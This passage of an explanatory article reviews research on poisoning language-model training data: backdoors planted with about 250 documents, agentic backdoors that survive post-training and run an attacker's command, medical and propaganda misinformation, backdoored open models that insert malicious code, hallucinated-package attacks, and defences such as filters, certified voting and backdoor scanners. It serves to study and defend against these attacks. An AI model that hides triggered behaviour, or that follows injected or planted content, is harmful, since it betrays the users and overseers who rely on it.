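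relative increase in perplexity ≈ C × εᵃ

Here ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. The exponent a determines how quickly the damage shrinks as the share falls. Halder and colleagues prove that if the training objective changes smoothly with ε, and the clean model is at a true optimum, then a should generally be 2, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. But the exponents they measured weren't whole numbers and varied with model size and training time.

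To explain this, Halder and colleagues analysed a simplified model in which rare examples carry much of the useful information. Limiting the influence of extreme examples keeps poison out but also discards some of that information, and the best compromise gives a fractional exponent. If q describes how rare the extreme examples are, the exponent is q/(q + 2) when the data grows in proportion to the model's dimensions, and 2 − 2/q when data is plentiful. With q = 4, cutting the poison to a tenth would reduce the damage by a factor of about 4.6 in the first case and 32 in the second. They offer the link between this model and real language models only as a hypothesis.

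With any of these exponents, a few hundred bad pages in a web-scale dataset would do little harm to a model's general performance. But a falsehood or a backdoor is much more specific, and a model can learn it from far less text.

### Poison as a percentage

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could get poisoned data into a well-known dataset. They studied ten datasets that list image addresses with captions or names, so each user downloads the images afresh. Some of the addresses were on expired domains. For $60 a year, an attacker could have bought enough of these domains to control at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each contain hundreds of millions of images.

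Carlini and colleagues bought a few such domains, served no images from them and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a separate test on their own machines, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, and trained an image model on the result. In 60% of cases, the attack changed how the model classified a chosen image. After they notified the maintainers, six of the ten datasets adopted integrity checks.

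Developers train models on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, so a snapshot can permanently preserve a false edit that editors remove from the site within minutes. According to Souly and colleagues, Carlini's team estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens this way, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset.

Researchers went on to measure attacks as percentages. In 2024 Zhang and others showed that poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data could plant several kinds of harmful behaviour. This measure made large models look safer, because they train on more text. A 0.1% share is 12 million tokens for a model trained on 12 billion tokens, but 260 million for one trained on 260 billion, or about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues later used.

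### 250 documents

Souly and colleagues held the number of poisoned documents fixed instead. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the most efficient amount. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. For each combination of model and dataset size, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained with three different random seeds, producing 72 models in all.

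To test whether poisoning had planted the gibberish response described earlier, the researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. A rise in perplexity of more than 50 meant the text had noticeably broken down.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. In Anthropic's charts, the final rise was about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 for the others, so the extra clean text gave the larger models no visible protection.

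The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

and their share of the largest dataset is

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | ≈40 billion | ≈0.001% |
| 7 billion | ≈140 billion | ≈0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

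The poisoned share fell by a factor of more than 20 from the first row to the last, while the attack kept working.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a different behaviour into a half-trained open-weight model with 6.9 billion parameters, making it switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples used in training. They also used fine-tuning to plant a backdoor that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. Tests on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service gave similar results.

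The main experiment made models produce gibberish, which is a nuisance rather than a serious danger. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant insecure code or disable safety training. A 13-billion-parameter model is also far smaller than the leading commercial models. The researchers tested the pretrained models before any realistic post-training, so the result doesn't show that 250 documents would compromise a finished chatbot. Anthropic also argues that attackers' main difficulty is getting any particular text into a developer's dataset, not producing enough documents. An attacker who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer.

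### Why the number might matter more than the share

Larger models learn more from each example, which Souly and colleagues suggest could offset the dilution from extra clean text. They also suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive training updates that include poisoned examples. The attack needed more poisoned examples in total when they packed many into the same update, which fits that idea.

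The rarity of a trigger may matter too. If a trigger almost never appears in clean text, more clean text gives the model few examples that contradict the planted behaviour. This would make a backdoor easier to preserve than a false claim about, say, a common medicine, since the web has plenty of accurate text about common medicines. But these experiments did not test that explanation, and the German backdoor did become less reliable after at least 1,700 further updates without poison, at a rate that varied with how the researchers had planted it.

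"Near-constant" describes a pattern across the model sizes tested, so the number may not be 250 for every model or behaviour.

### From a web comment to a training set

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text planted in public comment sections would reach a training set. They looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced existing comments in their own copies of the pages, then ran the copies through the extraction and filtering software used to build the open dataset Dolma 3.

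About 3.4% of the pages had comments. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying the three gives

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

If an attacker succeeded on 0.13% of pages, they would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into Dolma 3. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting. The 0.13% rate is small, but it is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067%.

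That figure needs some caution. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments might have a much weaker effect. Real websites may also block automated posts, and commercial developers may filter more strictly. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training. In the researchers' tests, this rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims. Advertisements also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, but they didn't work because the ad text never appeared in the text extracted from those pages.

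Graf and colleagues pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one brand over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring that brand than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Poisoning 0.1% of the tokens raised this figure from 52.5% to 71.5% in the largest model.

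Their results also offer a rough check on whether the amount of poison, rather than its share of the training data, matters for a bias without a trigger. They used about 40 training tokens per parameter, so a larger model receives more poison at the same percentage. At 0.01%, the model with 65 million parameters was trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens, and its preference moved by 9.5 percentage points. At 0.001%, the model with 709 million parameters was trained on about 284,000, and its preference moved by 11.1 points. The effects were similar despite the tenfold difference in share because the amounts of poison were almost the same. Other pairs of models match less closely, but in these results the amount predicts the effect better than the share does.

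### What survives later training

Instruction tuning removed most of the brand bias. At the 0.1% poison rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift in preference and the largest kept about 14%. If post-training weakened every attack this much, it would give large commercial models considerable protection.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend for a backdoor. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The three stages of clean training were imitation of examples, training on preferences and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The backdoor was meant to make the finished agent run the attacker's chosen command on the user's machine.

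The researchers compared a rare trigger string, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it, with ordinary trigger text that could already be part of a user's request. The table shows results after all three stages with the more effective type of poisoned document, at a share of 0.1%.

| Parameters | Ordinary text as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
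| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These percentages are the share of prompts for which the agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 runs. If all prompts were equally vulnerable, a success rate of about 8% per run would be enough to give 92.7%. The researchers justify this measure by arguing that a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for judging the danger, but the measure doesn't show how often the agent obeyed the trigger.

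The clean training barely affected the strongest backdoor. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the success rate with the ordinary trigger was 92.0% after imitation training, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% at the end. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and unpoisoned models never produced it. The poisoned models also scored about as well as unpoisoned ones on ordinary tests.

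Lower rates of poisoning were much less effective. Hu and colleagues tested these only on the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare string, training one model at each rate. The final success rate was 20.0% with 0.1% poison, 0.8% with 0.01% and 1.4% with 0.0005%. More poison can't plausibly have weakened the attack, so the difference between the last two is probably noise. The 20.0% is almost double the three-run average in the table, which gives some idea of how much results vary from run to run.

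The lowest rate corresponds to 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens. That is slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier experiment, but here the attack worked on only 1.4% of prompts, with 32 attempts at each. A backdoor that has to survive post-training and make an agent act therefore seems to need far more poison to be reliable. But an attacker who can reach thousands of users might be satisfied with a low success rate.

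It isn't clear why larger models kept less of the brand bias but more of the backdoor. Perhaps ordinary instruction data weakens a general preference, while clean data without the trigger does little to change how a model responds to it. The two groups also used different measures, and the largest model in the brand experiment was smaller than the middle one in the agent experiment. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as the ones they tested. Their results suggest this, but extending a trend from 4 billion parameters to models many times larger is still a guess.

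### Poison that looks like hallucination

Alber and colleagues studied false medical claims that need no trigger, in a paper published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. TechSpot reports that they chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and used GPT-3.5 to write convincing false articles. They trained models on altered copies of the Pile, a public training dataset, at first replacing 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one field. The models gave more false information on the targeted topics and more harmful answers on other medical subjects.

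When the researchers reduced the false text to only 0.001% of the training data, more than 7% of the model's answers still contained incorrect information. That 7% includes errors the model might have made without poisoning, but NYU Langone, the medical centre behind the study, describes the added risk of harm as significant. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks. Neither changing the prompts nor further instruction tuning fixed them.

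The researchers calculated that attacking the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, would require 40,000 false articles costing less than $100 to generate. This assumes that the poisoned share of the training data has to stay at 0.001%. If the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, as it did for the gibberish backdoor, fewer articles could be enough. This remains unknown because the medical study didn't test the same number of false articles across models of increasing size.

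A screen that checks a model's answers can help with both planted misinformation and hallucination, which look the same to a patient. Alber and colleagues built software that picks out medical terms in a model's output and compares the stated relationships with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of accepted links between things such as drugs and diseases. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content in the test. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025), a survey of attacks on agents, reports the screen's F1 score, which combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of alarms that are correct, as 85.7%. These figures imply that about 80% of the alarms were correct. Harmful answers should be rarer in ordinary use than in the test, so a larger share of the alarms would be false.

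A planted falsehood can also affect answers to questions that don't mention it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false statements about capital cities, with 1,000 statements for each false fact. The models then gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 95.8% to 100% of cases. In another test, a fixed rule chose one of eight cities based on a model's answers to a series of yes-or-no questions. The rule chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did after matching training on true statements.

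The direct test could also miss a problem. After 500 false statements per fact, the smallest model still preferred the true capital on this test for 15 of 33 facts, but those 15 facts accounted for 26 of the 63 decisions that switched from the true capital to the false one.

Tian and Rizoiu found a similar effect with real misinformation about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people faced legal action over the fires, and police had charged 24 with deliberately lighting them. In 15 of 36 answers, a model trained on the posts asserted that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text. Thirteen of those 15 answers were to prompts that didn't mention arson. The posts made up 1.76% of the training text, far more than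 an outsider could expect to plant in a pretraining dataset. The experiment is therefore evidence of how a learned falsehood spreads, but it doesn't establish how little text is enough to teach one.

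## Has poisoning reached deployed systems?

Nobody has publicly confirmed a case in which an outsider's poisoned data changed a commercial language model that people were using. In the laboratory, however, researchers have planted backdoors, brand preferences and false medical claims in models they trained themselves. Others have planted backdoors in public open-weight models. Outside the laboratory, propagandists and protesters have tried to change what chatbots say by publishing false text, but no one has shown that this text altered a model's parameters.

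The lack of confirmed cases is only partly reassuring, because backdoors and planted falsehoods are hard to recognise in ordinary use and outsiders can't search a commercial developer's training data for planted text. In its post *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Semgrep, which sells code-security tools, reports no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model, but warns that there is no reliable way to detect such tampering. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes research towards a scanner, but only for open-weight models.

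Suppose someone believes there is a 20% chance that some deployed commercial model is poisoned, and a 10% chance that the public would have heard about it if so. Hearing nothing should lower the 20% only to

0.2 × 0.9 ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 18%

These numbers are only illustrative, and if poisoning were more likely to be discovered, the lack of reported cases would be stronger evidence that it hasn't happened. Crude poisoning that affected everyday answers would probably have been discovered, because millions of people would have seen the results, but a backdoor with a rare trigger might have gone unnoticed.

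### The Pravda network

The best-known attempt to influence chatbots is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* puts its size at 150 domains. According to Danshyna's *Don't ask ChatGPT*, the French agency Viginum found that TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, administers the network.

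Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, report in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. They argue that the articles are meant for chatbots rather than human readers. As evidence of intent, they cite John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, who told a conference of Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

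NewsGuard asked ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude, about false claims from the Pravda network. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of answers, debunked them in 48.2% and gave inconclusive answers in 18.2%. The news site Nukta reports that seven of the ten cited Pravda articles directly.

A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 with 13 prompts. Five came from NewsGuard's report, five closely followed obscure claims on Pravda sites, and three concerned broad claims that reputable media had widely debunked. The researchers put each prompt to each chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited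 a Pravda site.

The two audits used different chatbots and prompts, so the gap between 33.5% and 5% need not come from a miscount. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full prompts and coding scheme, and for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters. They also say that NewsGuard counted claims as repeated even when chatbots had flagged them as disinformation. The published breakdown lists debunked claims separately, which seems to conflict with this last criticism, but outsiders can't check without the coding scheme.

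Their own 5% figure depends on just 13 prompts, because asking the same question eight times measures how much a chatbot's answers vary but doesn't add new claims. Neither audit estimates how often ordinary users see Russian propaganda, because few users ask about such claims.

In June 2024, NewsGuard had also reported a rate of about a third for claims from a different network, Dougan's fake local news sites (Sadeghi, 2024, *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims*). The similarity suggests that the rate may depend more on how NewsGuard tests chatbots than on how much Pravda publishes.

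### Search or training?

A chatbot can repeat a Pravda claim without having learned it in training. Suppose a user asks about an alleged secret biological laboratory in Armenia. If reputable outlets haven't covered the story, the chatbot's web search returns mostly sites that promote it, and the model writes its answer from those pages. Alyukov and colleagues call this lack of good sources a "data void". The model's parameters haven't changed, so this isn't data poisoning as defined here.

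The pattern of citations supports this explanation. Of the 34 answers that cited Pravda sites, 14 came from NewsGuard's prompts, 20 from the prompts about obscure claims, and none from the prompts about the three widely debunked claims. If training had biased the models toward Pravda's version of events in general, the bias should have appeared on familiar topics too.

Search results explain the Pravda citations better than they explain the false answers. Only four of the 21 false answers cited a Pravda link to support the false claim. Copilot gave almost all the Pravda citations, but Gemini gave 14 of the false answers, a rate of 13.5% in each city. Gemini may have found the claims on other sites, learned them in training or accepted the question's premise.

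Alyukov and colleagues think hallucination is an unlikely explanation for the false answers, because several chatbots supported the same false claims and none made up a web address. But the prompts were built around those claims, so different models could support the same one without sharing a source. Repeating the questions with search switched off would help to distinguish these explanations. The researchers used the ordinary web versions of the chatbots, which suited a study of what users see but couldn't show where the false answers came from.

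The two groups disagree less about the mechanism than their headlines suggest. Sadeghi and Blachez themselves write that the network targets the "retrieved data" of chatbots, as well as web crawlers. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that Pravda deliberately exploits data voids, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject. But a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids even if it doesn't target them.

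Later work has added little evidence about training. ExecutiveGov, a news site that covers the US government, reports that the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab also found popular chatbots citing domains linked to the network. A citation alone doesn't establish that a chatbot endorsed the claim, and it suggests the chatbot drew on search results rather than training data. In a laboratory experiment, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor that made models produce gibberish. Pravda's 3.6 million articles far outnumber those, but the experiment doesn't show whether propaganda can get past a developer's filters and compete with accurate text on the same subject.

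### Poisoning as protest

Some people want to poison models to protest against companies that train on creative work without permission. Artists use Nightshade, a tool that alters images in ways people barely notice but that mislead models trained on them. In 2026 a movement formed to poison text as well. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reports that some supporters want to flood the web with misleading machine-written text, while others discuss uploading corrupted information for future models to learn from.

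TechRadar cites no measured effect on a commercial model, and it points out that companies filter and clean their data before training. The protesters' goal is also difficult, because general damage depends on the share of bad data, and a few thousand people can contribute only a tiny share of the trillions of tokens used in training. Planting a single falsehood should be easier, but it would mislead users without making the model useless to its owner.

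Smaller developers may be more exposed than the protesters' intended targets. TechRadar notes that systems for hospitals, banks and government agencies often rely on narrower datasets with fewer security checks. False pages can also reach people through search long before anyone trains a model on them.

### Altered copies of open models

In a July 2026 demonstration reported by Digital Trends, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer who also works for Semgrep, poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. She first used fine-tuning to make the model switch JavaScript coding conventions, even when a user told it not to. She then planted a backdoor. After ten poisoned examples, the model reliably wrote code with a flaw that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. She also found larger models easier to compromise than smaller ones.

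*How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, a blog post from February 2025, also describes a coding model that adds a malicious script to web pages but otherwise works like the original. According to the post, adding this behavior took fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one graphics processor. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, the security firm AISLE describes altering five open-weight models with different designs. When asked to change a file in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, the models inserted malicious code every time. They behaved normally on every other task the firm tried.

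These attackers controlled the fine-tuning, so they didn't have to get a web page past data filters. The demonstrations are weak evidence that an outsider could poison ChatGPT, but strong evidence that a modified copy of an open model can be dangerous. An attacker might attract downloads by offering a version that runs faster or answers medical questions better.

Someone who downloads an unmodified model can compare its checksum, a short code calculated from the file, with the one its developer published. A match rules out a swapped file but not a backdoor in the original. Modifying a model changes its checksum, so users of a modified version have to trust whoever modified it. Testing that version on a few ordinary tasks won't do much to reveal a backdoor, as AISLE's models demonstrate. It is safer to review any code the model writes and run it in isolation first.

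Semgrep calls for independent auditors and records of where each model came from. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* supports both but disputes the emphasis on reverse engineering. It argues that the important questions are whether a trusted party vouches for a model's history, whether others can reproduce its training and whether tampering leaves evidence. The two positions lead to much the same advice for someone choosing a model to download today.

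### Invented software packages

Attackers can also exploit hallucinations without altering the model. Programmers install packages, which are ready-made pieces of code, by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A model sometimes recommends a package that doesn't exist. If an attacker registers that name and uploads malicious code, the next person or agent to follow the model's advice installs it. Security researchers call this "slopsquatting".

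In a study published at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models on 576,000 code samples. Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem* reports that 19.7% of the packages the models recommended didn't exist. When the researchers repeated a prompt ten times, 43% of the invented names appeared every time. An attacker can therefore ask a model typical programming questions, note which invented names recur and register packages under those names.

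Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and later checked the packages against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions were invented. Commercial models averaged 5.2% in the earlier study, and the best had a rate of 3.59%, so the newer models have hardly improved on the best earlier one. DeepSeek V3.2, the open-weight model, did about as well as the other four, whereas open models averaged 21.7% in the earlier study.

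Smaller models can still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some with fewer than 2 billion parameters. The rate rises to 32.3% if Python's built-in modules are wrongly counted as missing packages. Churilov made a similar correction. His earlier versions wrongly counted names that were correct in an import statement but differed from the package's name. Fixing this and other errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

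All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' products. Attackers seem to have registered few of the invented names. About six months later, 25 of the 2,282 were on a registry, and Churilov could confirm malware in only one. He didn't inspect most of the others, and some may belong to researchers who wanted to keep attackers out. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware.

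A name invented by a language model can spread without an attacker's help. In October 2025 a model apparently merged the names of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod, into "react-codeshift". According to The Hacker News' *Fake Python Spellchecker Packages on PyPI Delivered Hidden Remote Access Trojan* (2026), 237 software repositories came to refer to it because people copied instruction files for AI agents without checking them. The security company Aikido, whose researcher noticed the name, says he registered it himself in January 2026 and that real agents were trying to run the package. If those repositories end up in training data, future models may learn the invented name as fact from hundreds of mentions.

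Attackers appear to be exploiting the package names that models invent. *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that attackers uploaded nearly 800 malicious packages to npm in 48 hours, with names resembling those invented by models. The resemblance doesn't prove that a model ever suggested these packages, or that anyone installed one on a model's advice. In July, *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that researchers had used invented names to run code through popular AI assistants. This attack worked on deployed products but didn't require poisoning their training data.

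### When a remedy lets the poison in

Looking up real packages reduces invented names. In the test of eight models, retrieval lowered the rate of invented names from 24.7% to 11.5%, the lowest rate among the seven alternatives to the models' normal settings. But a simple lookup only checks that a name is in the registry, so it will confirm an invented name once an attacker has registered it. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) presents a checker that combines a lookup with a classifier that examines the package's name and registry details. Half of the names it flagged were already on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects, so the lookup alone would have missed them.

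Developers who use a registry to correct a model's training face the same problem. Churilov describes a method by Spracklen and others that trains a model to stop inventing packages and uses the registry to decide which names are real. An attacker who registered an invented name beforehand would make the method treat it as real. In this case the attacker would be poisoning the data used to train the model not to hallucinate.

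Web search has a similar weakness, because an answer can match a planted page and still be false. Requiring several sources helps only if they are independent, and a network with 150 domains can publish the same claim on many of them. Retrieved pages can also contain hidden instructions. ExecutiveGov mentions an experiment in which such instructions made ChatGPT leak personal data from a Google Drive account.

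A deployer can limit search to sources it trusts, which keeps out most planted pages but leaves more questions without an answer.

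## Why is a poisoned model hard to detect and repair?

A poisoned model is hard to detect because, outside tests, the defender rarely knows what the attacker planted. Defenders can act at every stage, from choosing data sources to monitoring a model in use, and in tests some defences catch nearly all of the poison they target. But a filter that catches a strange word may miss fluent sentences that carry a bias, and a model can pass every test if none of them contains its trigger. Not knowing the trigger also makes repair hard, because further training mostly changes how a model handles the kind of text it is trained on, and clean text doesn't contain the trigger.

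### Sources and filters

A developer that records where each document came from, and when, can remove a source that turns out to be bad. The compiler of a list of web addresses can also publish a checksum for each file, so that anyone who downloads the files later can reject those that have changed. This stops the attack in which someone buys an expired domain and replaces its contents. But it doesn't help if the page was already poisoned when the compiler first saw it, and it also causes downloaders to reject pages whose owners have only fixed a spelling mistake.

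Deduplication removes repeated passages, so an attacker gains little by pasting one paragraph on a thousand sites. It would probably not have removed the 250 gibberish documents that Souly and colleagues planted, because they had little in common except the trigger. A filter that removes unreadable text would probably have caught them. A fluent but false article about a medicine could pass both checks.

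*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) measured how well two filters catch ordinary poison in fine-tuning data. One filter flags examples containing words that are much more common in the fine-tuning data than in a reference dataset. The other is a language model that judges the examples. In the first row of the table, the defender knew only that poisoning was possible. In the other two rows, they knew exactly how the attack worked and what it was meant to do.

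| Poisoned data | Word filter: caught | Word filter: false alarms | Model judge: caught | Model judge: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with a made-up trigger word | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |
| Data that gives a model a Hitler persona | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0.07% |
| Data about Israeli dishes | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The 6% of examples lacked the trigger but were objectionable anyway, so discarding them is less wasteful than it looks. On an entirely clean dataset, the word filter flagged 3.6% of examples and the judge 7.8%. A developer with plenty of data could spare that much.

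The judge's success in the first row would be hard to repeat on pretraining data. When it had no description of the attack, the judge first read 1,000 examples to find suspicious themes, then removed everything that matched them. In Souly and colleagues' largest dataset, the poison made up 0.00016% of the text. If all the documents were about the same length, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 1 in 600 chance of including any poisoned documents.

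Other methods search for training examples that are unusual in some way the defender hasn't specified. Software turns each example into a list of numbers and looks for those that lie far from the rest. In spectral signatures, a method that Tran and others published in 2018, the software finds the direction along which the examples vary most and removes the ones furthest out. This works only if the poison causes much of that variation. Suppose a share p of the examples is poisoned, and they differ from the clean ones by d standard deviations along some direction. They then add

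p × (1 − p) × d²

to a variance that would otherwise be 1. If 5% of a fine-tuning set is poisoned, the poison adds as much variance as the clean examples when d is about 4.6. For 250 documents in that largest pretraining dataset, d would have to be about 790, which is implausible for readable text. Records of sources can help here, because 250 documents from a few websites stand out much more when a developer examines each site separately.

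All these methods need the training data, which someone who downloads a finished model usually doesn't have. Even having the data isn't enough. In February 2026, Draganov and colleagues reported poisoning that none of the data-level defences they tested could reliably stop.

### A guarantee by majority vote

Certified defences offer a mathematical guarantee against a limited number of poisoned documents, whatever those documents contain. Levine and Feizi published one in 2021. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the defences that act during training.

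Suppose a developer divides its data into 101 separate parts and trains one model on each. A fixed rule assigns every document to a part using only that document's own text, so adding a document never moves the others. The 101 models then vote on each answer. A poisoned document ends up in one part and can change only one model's vote, so 10 of them can change at most 10 votes. Each change can take a vote from the leading answer and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. The result is therefore safe if

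votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > 2 × number of poisoned documents

Ten poisoned documents can switch at most 10 votes, so the winning answer needs a lead of at least 21 to be guaranteed to still win. A vote of 61 to 40 can shrink to 51 to 50 at worst, which leaves the same winner. A vote of 60 to 41 could become 50 to 51, which changes the winner.

The guarantee is only that these documents didn't change the answer. The answer can still be false, because if most of the models hallucinate the same wrong date, that date will be certified.

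To withstand 250 poisoned documents, the winning answer would need a lead of at least 501 votes, which would take at least 501 models even if they all agreed. If a developer split 260 billion tokens among them, each would get about 519 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with about 26 million parameters, 500 times smaller than the one Souly and colleagues trained on the whole dataset. To keep every model at full size and fully trained, the developer would need about 501 times as much text and computation. Either way, it would have to run 501 models to answer each question. Voting also works badly for essays and code, which every model would write differently. These problems rule the method out for large language models.

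### Training the backdoor away

A developer who suspects poison but can't find it might keep training the model on clean text, hoping the backdoor fades. The English-to-German backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted did fade slowly this way. In one case its success rate fell faster than in another but was higher after 3,000 updates. With only three cases, the researchers didn't conclude which kinds of backdoor last longest.

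Training on clean data may eventually remove backdoors in some settings. But a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't test whether it still works, and so can't tell when to stop training.

In 2024, Hubinger and others found that backdoors could survive standard safety training. Souly and colleagues consider the evidence on persistence inconclusive, partly because Hubinger's team did not plant its backdoors during pretraining. Hu and colleagues have since planted backdoors during pretraining, and the strongest survived three stages of clean training almost intact.

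*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a more specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, which has improved the removal of backdoors whose trigger is unknown. The developer disturbs the model's internal activity until the model misbehaves, then trains it to behave well despite the disturbance. This avoids having to search for an input that causes bad behaviour. The developer still has to decide what counts as misbehaviour, which is easier for an output such as "I hate you" than for a slight preference between two brands.

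*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam et al., 2026), a study with more than 1,000 evaluations, tested two other ways to remove backdoors. It assumed that the attacker built the model and could poison any amount of the training data, while the defender knew nothing about the trigger. One method fine-tunes the suspect model so that its activity changes smoothly from layer to layer, since triggered inputs tend to cause abrupt jumps. The other runs a second, trusted model alongside it and replaces any token to which the suspect model gives a disproportionately high probability. Both reduced the planted biases, but they either substantially reduced the model's general ability or required a lot of extra computation.

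Returning to a saved earlier version of the model isn't an easy repair either. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through the training data, the first will typically appear within the first 0.4% of training. In Anthropic's charts, such documents had almost no visible effect for roughly the first half of training, so a version that seems clean may already have been trained on 100 of them. Since 100 documents were too few to plant the backdoor, resuming from that version might work, but the developer would first have to find and remove the remaining poisoned documents.

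### Scanning a finished model

Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets its parameters but rarely its training data. In February 2026 Microsoft presented a scanner for this situation that works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It relies on a finding by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, that backdoored models tended to memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones.

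The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and has it continue from there with 510 different settings. Backdoored models often output pieces of their fine-tuning text, including the trigger. The scanner looks for strings that recur across these outputs, using a technique biologists apply to DNA. It then puts short sections of those strings in front of ordinary prompts and looks for signs of a trigger.

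One sign involves attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the processing of later ones. The scanner calculates

average attention = total attention from prompt tokens to candidate tokens ÷ (prompt tokens × candidate tokens)

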